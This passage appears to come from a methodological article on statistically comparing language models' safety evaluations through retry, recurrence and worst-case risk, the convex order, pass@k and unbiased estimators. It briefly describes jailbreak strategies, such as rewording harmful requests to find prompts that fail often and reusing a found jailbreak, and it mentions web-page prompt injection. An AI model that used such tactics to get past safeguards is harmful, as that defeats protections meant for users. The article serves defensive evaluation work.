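Even a small change in wording can turn a retry into a new prompt with a very different failure probability. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective, and found that rephrasing could change the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Qwen2.5-7B's failure probability was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A hundred runs of the original would have about a 2% chance of producing at least one failure, compared with 45% for a single run of that rewording. An attacker who rewords the request before every attempt therefore draws a new value of P each time, so the fresh-prompt formula applies, with μ averaged over the wordings the attacker might use.

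### Recurring faults and very unsafe requests

Recurrence risk matters when a developer relies on repeated runs for protection. Suppose a system runs a model three times on each request and causes harm only if all three runs are harmful. This reduces the chance of harm on a random request from 1% to one in a million for model A, but leaves it at 1% for model B, because a prompt that makes one run of B harmful makes all three harmful.

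Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program so that the correct versions can outvote a faulty one. Knight and Leveson reported in 1986 that such versions do not fail independently. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts that Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 theory had explained this by the fact that some inputs are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies their theory to AI models that write software and others that check it. The theory uses a difficulty function, the probability of failure on a given input, which corresponds to P. If two versions have the same difficulty function and fail independently on each given input, they both fail on a random input with probability E[P²] = μ² + Var(P). This exceeds μ², the probability under complete independence, whenever difficulty varies.

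Programs written by AI agents show the same excess. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test of 48 such programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, about 3.7 times the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Worst-prompt risk matters when someone can find an unsafe request that they and others can then reuse. Jones and colleagues treat the highest failure probability among n attempted attacks as a proxy for the "most effective jailbreak", where a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training. Anthropic similarly says of prompt injection that one malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. On this measure, model B is much worse than model A, even though most of its prompts are perfectly safe.

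The result for worst-prompt risk concerns the expected highest value of P. Angell and colleagues instead compute the chance that the highest value among n prompts exceeds a threshold τ. This chance equals 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, where F is the cumulative distribution function of P, and a spread can raise or lower it. Among 100 prompts, the chance that at least one has a failure probability above 0.5 is zero for model A and 0.634 for model B. With a threshold of 0.005, the chance is 1 for model A and still 0.634 for model B. The share of prompts with a failure probability above τ, which Jones and colleagues call the behaviour frequency, can also rise or fall under a spread. An evaluator who reports either figure should choose the threshold before seeing the models' results.

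### The number of harmful runs in a batch

Sometimes we care about how many runs in a batch are harmful. If each of n runs uses a freshly drawn prompt, this total has a binomial distribution that depends only on n and μ, so two models with equal harm rates again have the same distribution. The distributions can differ when the n runs share a prompt.

In that case the convex order carries over from P to the total. Let N be the number of harmful runs among n runs on a prompt with failure probability p, and let φ be a convex function. The second derivative of E[φ(N)] with respect to p is

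n(n − 1) E[φ(M + 2) − 2φ(M + 1) + φ(M)],

where M is the number of harmful runs among n − 2 runs on the same prompt. Convexity of φ means that the expression in brackets is never negative, so E[φ(N)] is a convex function of p. If P is more spread for one model than for another, its average of E[φ(N)] over prompts is therefore at least as large. This holds for every convex φ, so that model's totals are higher in the convex order.

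The directions in which retry risk and recurrence risk change are special cases. The function that is 1 at 0 and zero elsewhere is convex on the whole numbers from 0 to n, and its expectation is the chance that no run is harmful. The function that is 1 at n and zero elsewhere is also convex, and its expectation is the chance that every run is harmful.

Models A and B each average one harmful response in 100 runs on a random prompt. Model A produces 0, 1 or 2 harmful responses for about 92% of prompts, whereas model B produces either 0 or 100. If a moderation team can handle five harmful responses per prompt, the expected number beyond those five is about 0.0006 for model A and 0.95 for model B.

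### The same quantities in tests of capability

Researchers who measure what models can do have standard names for two of these quantities. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the measure from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues and used it for programming problems, where automatic tests can pick out a correct program. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, because a customer-service agent has to be reliable every time. If S is the success probability of a random task, then

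pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − S)ᵏ] and pass^k = E[Sᵏ].

With "harm" in place of "success", pass@k is retry risk and pass^k is recurrence risk. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) treats the attack success rate at k as pass@k for attempts to break a model's safeguards. The analogy is limited because pass@k, as Chen and colleagues describe it, is the result of letting an oracle choose the best of k samples. An attacker benefits fully from k attempts only if they can recognise a working answer among the failures.

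Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved three of their problems with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt, an average of about 0.358. Averaged over these problems, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts (pass@10) is 0.631, and the chance of ten successes in ten attempts (pass^10) is 0.116. If the model had solved each problem with probability 0.358, pass@10 would be 0.988 and pass^10 about 0.00003. The spread across problems lowers the chance of succeeding at least once and raises the chance of succeeding every time.

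The same effect appears in Yao and colleagues' results. GPT-4o completed about 61% of attempts at retail customer-service tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%, which they took as a sign of inconsistency. But if it had had the same 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been only 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The difference comes from tasks that GPT-4o completed much more reliably than its average.

Both formulas assume that one attempt does not change the starting point for the next, a condition that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states explicitly. Testers can reset a simulated shop between attempts, but in a real shop, an agent that has already issued a refund faces a different task when it tries again.

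Pass@k and pass^k swap roles when success means a harmless response, so it is easy to use the wrong one for a safety concern. The pass^k of harmless behaviour is E[(1 − P)ᵏ], which is one minus the retry risk of harm, and its pass@k is one minus the recurrence risk. A developer who reports that a model "stayed safe in all ten runs" on 95% of prompts has therefore measured the exposure to a retrying attacker. The developer cannot tell from that figure whether the remaining 5% of prompts fail occasionally or every time.

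The two agents that tied in Rupawalla's test illustrate the exchange. For success, Gemini had a higher pass^4 than Grok (10.2% against 3.1%) but a lower pass@8 (76% against 88%). For failure, Gemini had the lower retry risk over eight attempts, since it failed at least once on 24 of the 25 tasks and Grok did so on all 25. But Gemini had the higher recurrence risk, since it failed every attempt on six tasks and Grok did so on three. Replacing P by 1 − P does not change the spread, so the same model has the more spread-out probabilities under either description. More spread in Gemini's probabilities would produce all four differences, although 25 tasks are too few to rule out chance.

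Training can change the average and the spread together. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. The success rate on a single attempt rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in all five. With five attempts per task, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it had almost disappeared. They interpret this as the model becoming more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. If the trained behaviour had been harmful, ordinary users would have encountered it more often, but an attacker with 20 tries would have been hardly more likely to elicit it.

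## Checking the order, and what to do when it is absent

The threshold test for the convex order works the same way for severity as for failure probability per prompt. The test compares plots of each model's expected excess, E[(X − t)₊], against the threshold t. With equal means, the order ranks the two models if one curve is never below the other, and leaves them unranked if the curves cross.

### Excess curves and tail averages

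This check is short when scores are graded. As Bellini, Klar and Müller note in *Expectiles, Omega Ratios and Stochastic Ordering*, the excess curve of a discrete distribution is piecewise linear. It bends only at scores the model can receive, so two curves in the right order at every such score are in the right order everywhere. On a scale with the grades 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the excess over 0 is the mean, which is the same for both models, and the excess over 1 is zero, so only the thresholds 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 need to be compared.

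Imagined models D and E both have a mean severity of 0.0675:

| Severity score | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of D's runs | 88% | 5% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Share of E's runs | 90% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Expected excess over this score, D | 0.0675 | 0.0375 | 0.0200 | 0.0050 | 0 |
| Expected excess over this score, E | 0.0675 | 0.0425 | 0.0225 | 0.0100 | 0 |

E's excess is at least as large as D's in every column, so D is below E in the convex order. E therefore has the higher expected worst score for every k ≥ 2. At k = 50, the expected worst score is 0.943 for E and 0.891 for D.

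The same check works with tail averages. The worst tenth of runs average 0.625 for D and 0.675 for E, and the worst twentieth average 0.85 for D and 0.95 for E. D's tail average is not higher than E's at any level. Single percentiles are less helpful because E scores higher at the 92.5th percentile (0.5 against 0.25), but D scores higher at the 94.5th (0.75 against 0.5).

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) combined eight automatic quality metrics into one score per response, using 5,000 samples from a set of instructions. Higher scores were better, so the risky tail was the lower one. The models' percentile curves gave no clear ranking, but their tail averages did, and Flan-T5 was the riskiest. Flan-T5 had ranked sixth on a common benchmark summary, the average share of comparisons a model wins, because that measure ignores how badly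 a model does when it loses.

### One crossing is enough

A quicker test needs only a plot of the two cumulative distribution functions, F for X and G for Y. If the means are equal, and G is at or above F up to some score and at or below F after it, then X ≤cx Y. Rajba (2017), in *On some recent applications of stochastic convex ordering theorems*, attributes this result to Ohlin. It follows from Rothschild and Stiglitz's test, which requires that the area under G − F from 0 up to any score is never negative. Here that area grows until the curves cross and then shrinks. It ends at zero because the means are equal, so it is never negative.

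In the earlier example, model A scores 0.25 in 8% of runs and model B scores 1 in 2%. A's cumulative distribution is 0.92 below a score of 0.25 and 1 from there on, while B's is 0.98 below a score of 1. The curves cross once, at 0.25, so no further calculation is needed to establish the order.

A single crossing of the cumulative distributions is sufficient for the convex order but not necessary. For example, E is above D in the convex order even though their cumulative distributions cross three times. E's is higher between 0 and 0.25, lower from 0.25 to 0.5, higher from 0.5 to 0.75, and lower after that.

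Rajba also gives a rule, due to Szostok, for curves that cross more than once. If the means are equal and the number of crossings is even, neither distribution is above the other, because G − F has the same sign at both ends of the scale. If that sign is positive, the running area starts out positive but must be negative just before the end, since it is still rising to zero. If the number of crossings is odd and at least three, one has to compare the areas between the curves, which amounts to the full check.

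### Variance can point the wrong way

Since the more spread-out of two ordered distributions has the larger variance, it is tempting to take the model with the larger variance as the one with the worse worst case. But suppose model Q scores 0.5 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, while model R scores 1 with probability 0.02 and otherwise 4/49, or about 0.08. Both have mean 0.1. Q's variance is 0.040 and R's is 0.017, yet which of them has the higher expected worst score depends on the number of runs:

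| Independent runs, k | Expected worst score, Q | Expected worst score, R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| 10 | 0.4463 | 0.2496 |
| 30 | 0.4994 | 0.4990 |
| 31 | 0.4995 | 0.5091 |
| 100 | 0.5000 | 0.8782 |

The expected worst score over k runs is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8ᵏ) for Q and 1 − (45/49) × 0.98ᵏ for R. Q's is higher from k = 2 to k = 30, and R's is higher from k = 31. Q's frequent scores of 0.5 give it the larger variance and, over a few runs, the higher expected worst score. With more runs, Q still never scores above 0.5, whereas R becomes increasingly likely to have produced a 1.

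The convex order does not rank Q and R, because Q has the larger expected excess over every threshold between 0 and 4/9, while R has the larger expected excess over every threshold between 4/9 and 1. The pair is also unranked by Szostok's rule, since the cumulative distributions cross twice.

Once R moves ahead of Q at k = 31, the ranking never switches back. *On the Expectations of Maxima of Sets of Independent Random Variables* (Tokarev and Borovkov, 2009) allows k to take any positive value, whole or not, and shows that the difference between two expected maxima is zero at no more values of k than the number of times the cumulative distributions cross. The distributions of Q and R cross twice, so the difference can be zero at no more than two values of k. One is k = 1, where the means are equal, and the other lies between 30 and 31, where the ranking switches.

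Tokarev and Borovkov also prove that the distribution with the heavier upper tail has the larger expected maximum once k is large enough. With graded scores, this is the model that can reach the higher top grade or, if both can reach the same one, the model that reaches it more often. They give an example in which the ranking switches infinitely many times on a scale without an upper limit. With a finite set of grades, the distributions can cross only finitely many times, so the ranking can switch only finitely many times.

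### Expected maxima can agree without the convex order

Even if one model's expected maximum is at least as large as another's for every k, the two may not be in convex order. In de la Cal and Cárcamo's counterexample, one variable is −3/4 or 3/4 with equal probability, and the other is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Adding 1 to each value and halving the result fits them to a severity scale without affecting the comparison. The two-score model then scores 1/8 or 7/8, and the three-score model scores 0, 1/2 or 1. Both have mean 0.5.

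The three-score model has a higher expected worst score than the two-score model for every k ≥ 2. The values are 0.722 and 0.688 for two runs and 0.833 and 0.781 for three, and they approach 1 and 0.875 as k grows. But the three-score model's expected excess over 0.5 is smaller, 0.167 against 0.188, so it is not above the two-score model in the convex order. It is not below it either, because only the three-score model can score above 0.875.

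This can happen because the upper integral H(s), the part of the mean that comes from runs above level s, is larger for the two-score model only when s is between 4/9 and 5/9. For instance, the worst half of its runs average 0.875, compared with 0.833 for the three-score model. The expected maximum is a weighted sum of H over all levels, and for every k the three-score model's advantage at other levels outweighs its disadvantage in this narrow range.

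Requiring only that E[max(X₁, …, Xₖ)] ≤ E[max(Y₁, …, Yₖ)] for every k therefore defines a weaker order. De la Cal and Cárcamo trace it to Downey and Maier (1992), in *Orderings arising from expected extremes, with an application*, and to Wang and Young (1998), in *Ordering risks*. Wang and Young started from the theory of distorted probabilities that Yaari (1987) proposed in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*. In that theory, a person values an uncertain loss at

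∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) dw(u),

where w is an increasing function from 0 to 1 that describes the distortion. If w(u) = uᵏ, this is exactly the expected maximum of k draws. Each number of uses thus corresponds to one person in Yaari's theory, and the more uses there are, the more that person dwells on bad outcomes. When the means are equal, the convex order requires everyone with a convex w to agree on which loss is worse. The weaker order requires agreement only among those with w(u) = uᵏ.

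*Characterization of stochastic orders by L-functionals* (Sordo and Ramos, 2007) gives a condition between the two orders that can make it unnecessary to check every k separately. It uses the integral of H from each level x up to 1. If this integral is at least as large for Y at every x, and Y's mean is at least as large, then every Yaari valuation in which both w and its derivative are convex is at least as large for Y. The powers uᵏ with k ≥ 2 all qualify. In the counterexample, the three-score model has the larger H above level 5/9 and the smaller H between 4/9 and 5/9, and the area between the curves is eight times as large in the first range as in the second. Its integral is therefore never smaller, so this single comparison covers every k. Repeating the integration gives a family of successively weaker orders, known as inverse stochastic dominance, which *Moment inequalities for higher-order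 (inverse) stochastic dominance* (2026) studies.

The weaker order is enough for an evaluator who only wants to compare the expected worst of k independent draws, and it can rank more pairs of models than the convex order. It suits worst-prompt risk, the expected highest failure probability among k prompts, because probabilities have a natural scale. It is not enough for retry risk and recurrence risk, which depend on averages of convex functions of the failure probability, because models ordered by their expected maxima need not be ordered the same way by those averages.

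Severity is a further reason to prefer the convex order when it is available, because it also correctly ranks models by expected worst damage when damage is an increasing convex function of the score, which the weaker order may not do. Suppose that in the counterexample only the part of a score above 0.5 does damage. The expected worst damage over two runs is then 0.281 for the two-score model and 0.278 for the three-score model, which reverses the ranking by expected worst score.

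### The chance of crossing a threshold is a separate question

As with failure probabilities per prompt, a spread can raise or lower the chance that the worst of k runs exceeds a threshold t, which is 1 − F(t)ᵏ. For 50 runs of models A and B:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the worst score exceeds 0.2 | 0.985 | 0.636 |
| Chance that the worst score exceeds 0.5 | 0 | 0.636 |
| Expected worst score | 0.246 | 0.636 |

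The expected worst score is the area under the curve of these chances as t goes from 0 to 1. A's curve is higher, at 0.985, but drops to zero at t = 0.25, so its area is 0.985 × 0.25 ≈ 0.246. B's curve stays at 0.636 until t = 1, so its area is 0.636.

This kind of disagreement is unavoidable when two different distributions have the same mean, because their cumulative distribution functions must cross. Each model is therefore more likely than the other to exceed some thresholds. Testing for more uses does not resolve the disagreement, because the model with the lower F(t) has the higher chance of exceeding t for every number of uses k. The comparison therefore depends on the threshold. If a safety policy forbids any run above 0.75, for instance, the relevant comparison is how often each model exceeds 0.75, not how spread out its results are.

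A model is above another in the usual stochastic order if it is at least as likely to exceed each threshold. Its mean must then be higher, unless the two distributions are identical. Sordo and Ramos remark that this order performs poorly on real data because a large proportion of pairs fail to satisfy it.

### Models with different average harm

Two real models will rarely have exactly the same mean. The increasing convex order, written X ≤icx Y, drops that requirement and keeps the rest of the check. If X ≤icx Y, Y's average harm is at least as high as X's, because the expected excess over a score of 0 is the mean. As with equal means, Y's expected maximum is at least as high as X's for every k. Sordo and Ramos add that if these expected maxima are equal for any one k ≥ 2, X and Y have the same distribution.

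*Environmental Noise Variability in Population Dynamics Matrix Models* (2009) describes X ≤icx Y as meaning that X is, in a sense, both "smaller" and "less variable" than Y, but notes that the order does not determine which has the larger variance. For example, if Y is always 0.5, and X is 0.5 half the time and 0 otherwise, then X ≤icx Y even though X has the larger variance.

This order fails when the model with less harm on average has the heavier tail, which is perhaps the most awkward case for a developer. Suppose B's developers halve its failure rate, so that it scores 1 in only 1% of runs. Its mean severity falls to 0.01, half that of A. Over 24 runs, B's expected worst score is now slightly below A's, 0.214 against 0.216. Over 25 runs it is slightly above, 0.222 against 0.219, and it stays above for every larger k because the cumulative distributions cross only once. A release decision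 based on mean severity would therefore favour B, even though B has the higher expected worst score in any deployment of more than 24 independent runs.

Another option is to adjust the scores so that the means agree. De la Cal and Cárcamo describe two orders that do this. The dilation order subtracts each variable's mean before applying the convex order, and the Lorenz order, used to study income inequality, divides by the mean instead. The improved B is more spread out than A in the Lorenz order, so its expected worst score is a larger multiple of its average for every k ≥ 2. For two runs the multiple is 1.99 for B and 1.92 for A, although A's expected worst score is nearly twice as high in absolute terms. These orders are useful for describing how concentrated a model's harm is, but they should not be used to decide which model is safer, because they discard the difference in average harm.

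### Choosing a comparison when no order holds

If the curves cross, any ranking requires a further choice. When the number of uses is known, the natural choice is to set k to that number and compare the expected worst scores. Q is worse than R for 10 runs but better for 100. This method compares the quantity of interest and never contradicts the convex order where that order exists. However, k is often a guess, and a single figure doesn't show how much the ranking depends on it. Reporting the switching point, here between 30 and 31 runs, shows this dependence and takes little extra work. The number of crossings limits how many switching points there can be.

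An evaluator who does not know how many times a model will be used can instead fix a tail level and compare, for example, the average harm in the worst 1% of runs. This average describes the distribution of harm, so it does not require future runs to be independent. It is also a coherent risk measure, as the term is used in finance, and Bellini and colleagues point out that all such measures respect the increasing convex order. But the choice of level can determine the ranking, just as the choice of k can. The worst 5% of runs average 0.5 for Q and 0.449 for R, while the worst 1% average 0.5 for Q and 1 for R. The ranking changes at about 4.4%. If a regulator sets the level in advance for all developers, they cannot choose one that favors their own model.

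A third approach is to accept an order that nearly holds. Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy introduced "almost stochastic dominance" in 2002, and Nitsure and colleagues adapted it to language models. They square the difference between the two models' integrated quantile curves at each level and compute the share of the total that comes from levels where the order fails. This violation ratio is 0 if the order holds and 1 if it holds in reverse. An evaluator accepts the ranking when the ratio is below a chosen limit.

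If violations are allowed up to a set limit, a trivial crossing no longer prevents a ranking. This is especially useful with limited data, because a strict order is hard to establish at every level. The limit is arbitrary, though, and Nitsure and colleagues found it difficult to set one that would rank many models consistently. They therefore averaged each model's violation ratios against all the others and ranked the models by that average. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral, 2024) uses a two-dimensional index to cover both strict and almost dominance.

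A more serious problem for worst cases is that the ratio measures a violation's size but not its location. In the counterexample of de la Cal and Cárcamo, the claim that the three-score model is more spread out has a violation ratio of 1/33, or about 3%. That violation is in the middle of the distribution and doesn't affect the ranking by expected worst score at any k. For Q and R, the claim that Q is more spread out has a ratio of only about 0.1%, which is below almost any limit. Yet R has the higher expected worst score from 31 runs onwards, because the whole violation lies in the worst 4.4% of runs. Approximate dominance is therefore reasonable for a general ranking of many models, but when a model will be used many times, an evaluator should first check the top end of the curves, where even a very small violation can reverse the result.

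## Estimating the comparison from a finite evaluation

An evaluator has to estimate the true excess curves of two models from a table of results with n runs on each of m prompts. The evaluator should first fix the judge and the sampling settings, then collect the same number of runs per prompt from both models, because two identical models can appear to be ordered if one has fewer runs per prompt. The next steps are to test that the means are close, estimate the curves or expected maxima, and then test the order.

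### The judge and the runs

Sampling settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, can change every failure probability, so both models need the same settings throughout. They also need the same judge, and its errors have to be measured. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) checked an automated judge against 200 responses that one of them had scored without seeing the judge's labels. The judge agreed with the human on 80.0% of responses and caught 76.0% of those the human called failures. Agreement was lower on the benchmark's full three-level scale, so they kept only the yes-or-no labels.

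Averaging over more runs does not remove the bias caused by a judge's errors. Suppose a judge flags 80% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones. A prompt with failure probability P appears to have failure probability 0.05 + 0.75P. A true probability of 1% is measured as 5.75%, and differences between prompts shrink by a quarter. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's error rates from a calibration set with known labels and uses them to correct the measured rates. For a five-grade scale, this requires a table of 25 probabilities, one for each pair of true grade and judge's grade. If the judge makes different errors on the two models' responses, each model needs its own table.

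Asking a model judge the same question several times is a poor substitute for human labels, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compares a statistical model that treats repeated verdicts as independent with one that allows them to be correlated. The model that assumed independence gave intervals about twelve times narrower on one benchmark and underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 settings.

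The number of runs per prompt greatly affects the estimated distribution of P but barely changes the estimated harm rate. Broadwater and Broadwater ran Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts, five times each and then, separately, 150 times each. The harm rate was 7.50% with five runs and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554.

### Testing that the means are close

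The convex order requires equal means, and an ordinary significance test cannot establish that two means are equal. The test assumes no difference, and a small evaluation will usually fail to reject that assumption. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. To support such a claim, a tester has to show that the difference is smaller than a margin set in advance.

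The standard equivalence test is a pair of one-sided tests, known as TOST. The null hypothesis is that the true means differ by at least ε, the smallest difference that matters in practice. The evaluator tests each direction separately and accepts equivalence only after rejecting a difference of ε or more in both. At the 5% level, this happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −ε and ε. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale and pairs the scores that the same text segment received under two conditions. Pairing removes the variation between easy and hard segments. In a safety evaluation, pairing scores by prompt likewise removes the variation between prompts.

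Two means can be detectably different and still count as equivalent within a chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 percentage points to compare accuracy in the two languages. All 12 models tested had equivalent accuracy in both languages by this standard, although a conventional paired test found differences of up to 4.8 points for four of them.

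Comparing worst cases requires a narrow equivalence margin for mean severity. The weight k uᵏ⁻¹ in the formula for the expected maximum can be as high as k, so an increase of ε in mean severity can raise the expected worst score over k runs by up to kε. To keep that effect to at most 0.05 for 50 runs, the margin can be no wider than 0.001. Suppose two models each score 1 in 2% of runs and otherwise 0, and the evaluator runs every prompt once, using separate prompts for each model. For an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test, a margin of 0.01 takes about 3,400 runs of each model, and a margin of 0.001 takes about 340,000. Using the same prompts for both models reduces these numbers if the models tend to fail on the same ones. An evaluator who still cannot do enough runs should test the increasing convex order instead, since it does not require equal means.

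### Estimating the expected worst of k runs

To estimate the expected maximum of k draws from N independent scores, one can take every possible set of k scores, note the highest in each, and average. There is no need to list the sets. With the scores sorted so that x₍₁₎ is the smallest, x₍ᵢ₎ is the highest in a set when the other k − 1 members come from the i − 1 scores below it. The average is therefore

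Σᵢ₌ₖᴺ [C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k)] x₍ᵢ₎,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, prove that this estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated evaluations equals the true value. They use it to train models on the best of several attempts. For harm scores, the same formula estimates the worst.

Suppose five runs score 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and k = 2. Of the ten possible pairs, four have a highest score of 1, three of 0.5, two of 0.25 and one of 0. The estimate is the average of these highest scores, (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.6. For k = 3 it is 0.775, and for k = 5 it is 1, the highest score observed. The formula cannot be used for k above 5, the number of runs. Walder and Karkhanis prove for yes-or-no outcomes that no unbiased estimator exists when k exceeds the number of runs,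 so larger k requires extrapolation.

A more obvious estimate treats the observed scores as the whole distribution and draws from them with replacement. For the same five scores and k = 2, this gives 0.55. It is lower because the second draw has a one-in-five chance of repeating the first, which adds no new chance of a high score. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied the best result to expect from a given number of attempts at tuning a model. They proved that this plug-in estimator is biased and derived the unbiased alternative.

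*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless recommends the plug-in estimator. In its simulations with 30 scores, the unbiased estimator varied most from sample to sample, and the plug-in estimator was closer to the truth on average. In a second test, with 15 to 30 results drawn from each of two real tuning searches and k set to the number drawn, the unbiased estimator picked the wrong model more often. Setting k = N is the least favourable case for the unbiased estimator, because it then equals the single highest score. The plug-in estimator is also biased low, so it tends to understate worst-case harm. An evaluator can largely avoid this trade-off between variance and bias by collecting many more scores than k.

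The N scores must be independent, but scores from runs on the same prompt are not. With ten runs on each of 300 prompts, about 98% of all sets of 50 runs include at least two from the same prompt. Because these runs tend to have similar scores, pooling all 3,000 scores gives an estimate that is too low for 50 uses on fresh prompts. One remedy is to pick one run per prompt at random, apply the formula with N = 300, and average the result over many such selections.

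### Any harmful run, or every run harmful

For retry risk and recurrence risk, the evaluator works prompt by prompt. If c of the n runs on a prompt were harmful, the unbiased estimates are

any of k runs harmful: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all k runs harmful: C(c, k) / C(n, k).

The ratio C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is the share of sets of k runs that contain no harmful run, and C(c, k) / C(n, k) is the share that contain only harmful runs. The evaluator computes both ratios for each prompt, then averages each over prompts. Milletarì and Kundu point out that applying a formula for k runs to the pooled average rate generally gives a different quantity.

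If two of ten runs were harmful, the estimated chance of at least one harmful run in five is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.778. Plugging the observed rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives 0.672. The estimated chance that two runs are both harmful is 1/45, or about 0.022, whereas plugging 0.2 into p² gives 0.04. On average, plugging in the observed rate underestimates the chance of at least one harmful run and overestimates the chance that both runs are harmful. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the observed rate fluctuates around the true probability, which lowers the average of the concave function 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and raises the average of the convex function pᵏ.

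If none of a prompt's runs are harmful, the evaluator estimates both chances as zero. The estimated standard error is also zero if the evaluator plugs the observed rate into the variance formula. Milletarì and Kundu warn that neither figure proves the true probability is zero.

### Why observed rates look more spread out than they are

The same fluctuations distort the comparison of two models' spread. A prompt's observed failure rate is its true failure probability plus an error that averages zero, whatever the true probability is. By Strassen's theorem, the observed rates are a mean-preserving spread of the true ones, so an evaluator who plots them will tend to see more spread than the model has.

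Suppose a model's true failure probability is 0.05 on every prompt, with no spread at all, and the evaluator makes ten runs per prompt. The observed rates will look like this:

| Observed failure rate | 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of prompts | 59.9% | 31.5% | 7.5% | 1.2% |

Judging by the observed rates, the model appears perfectly safe on most prompts and quite unsafe on a few. Among 100 prompts, the highest observed rate averages about 0.28, although no prompt has a failure probability above 0.05. Treating the observed rates as the true probabilities would also overstate the chance that two runs on a prompt are both harmful (0.00725 instead of 0.0025) and understate the chance of at least one harmful run in ten (0.28 instead of 0.40). The unbiased estimators correct these last two errors but not the error in the highest rate, because they do not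 recover the true probability of any individual prompt.

With n runs per prompt, the variance of the observed rates is

(1 − 1/n) Var(P) + μ(1 − μ)/n.

The second term is present even if P does not vary, and it is larger when n is small. Two identical models would therefore appear to differ if one had five runs per prompt and the other twenty. Given the rate over all twenty runs, five of them chosen at random have that same expected rate, so the five-run rates are a mean-preserving spread of the twenty-run rates.

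If both models have the same mean and the same n, the second term cancels, and the difference between the observed variances is (1 − 1/n) times the true difference. The observed difference therefore has the right sign, but at n = 1 it is zero. To estimate Var(P), an evaluator can subtract the second term from the observed variance and divide the result by (1 − 1/n).

When both models have the same number of runs per prompt, n, and one model's failure probabilities are above the other's in the convex order, its counts of harmful runs are too, as the earlier result on batches shows. A clear violation of the order among the counts therefore rules it out among the probabilities. But ordered counts do not prove that the probabilities are ordered. For example, with two runs per prompt and equal means, the counts are always ordered one way or the other, because their distribution depends only on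 the mean and variance of P.

With severity scores, the quantity of interest is the score of a single run, so the extra spread comes from the judge. Suppose one judge gives 0.5 to every response whose true severity is 0.5, while another gives it 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. Both are right on average, but a model's scores are more spread out under the second judge. Errors at the ends of the scale cannot average zero, because a judge can only score a harmless response too high and a maximally severe one too low. A real judge's errors are therefore likely to change the mean as well as the spread.

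### Why resampling must be by prompt

Repeated runs on one prompt are not additional prompts. Milletarì and Kundu show the consequence with simulated data for 20 tasks, each with its own success probability drawn evenly from 0 to 1 and 20 runs. The average success rate was 0.4825. If the 400 results were all independent, its standard error would be 0.025. Taking the tasks into account, it was 0.073, almost three times as large. The variance of an average over m prompts with n runs each is

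[Var(P) + E[P(1 − P)]/n] / m.

Extra runs reduce only the term divided by n. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error in this example would still be about 0.065, because the evaluation covers only 20 tasks. For a fixed total number of runs, the estimate of the mean is therefore most precise with many prompts and one run on each. But one run per prompt gives no information about the spread of P, and the unbiased estimates of retry and recurrence risk need at least k runs per prompt.

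The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, simulates repeating an evaluation by drawing from the observed data with replacement. Here the evaluator should draw whole prompts, keeping all the runs of both models on each one, and recompute the difference between the excess curves each time. A few thousand repetitions show how much that difference varies. Broadwater and Broadwater used 2,000 prompt-level resamples for their confidence intervals. If the prompts come in families, such as rewordings of a single request, the evaluator should draw whole families.

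This uncertainty applies to new prompts from the same source. For claims about the tested prompts alone, only the randomness of the runs matters, and in the simulated example that part of the standard error was about 0.020. Pooling the runs is not suited to either purpose. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a finding from repeated runs on coding problems that the pooled interval was about twice the correct width for the fixed set of problems and about half the correct width for new ones. Neither standard error accounts for differences between the tested prompts and those the model will receive in use.

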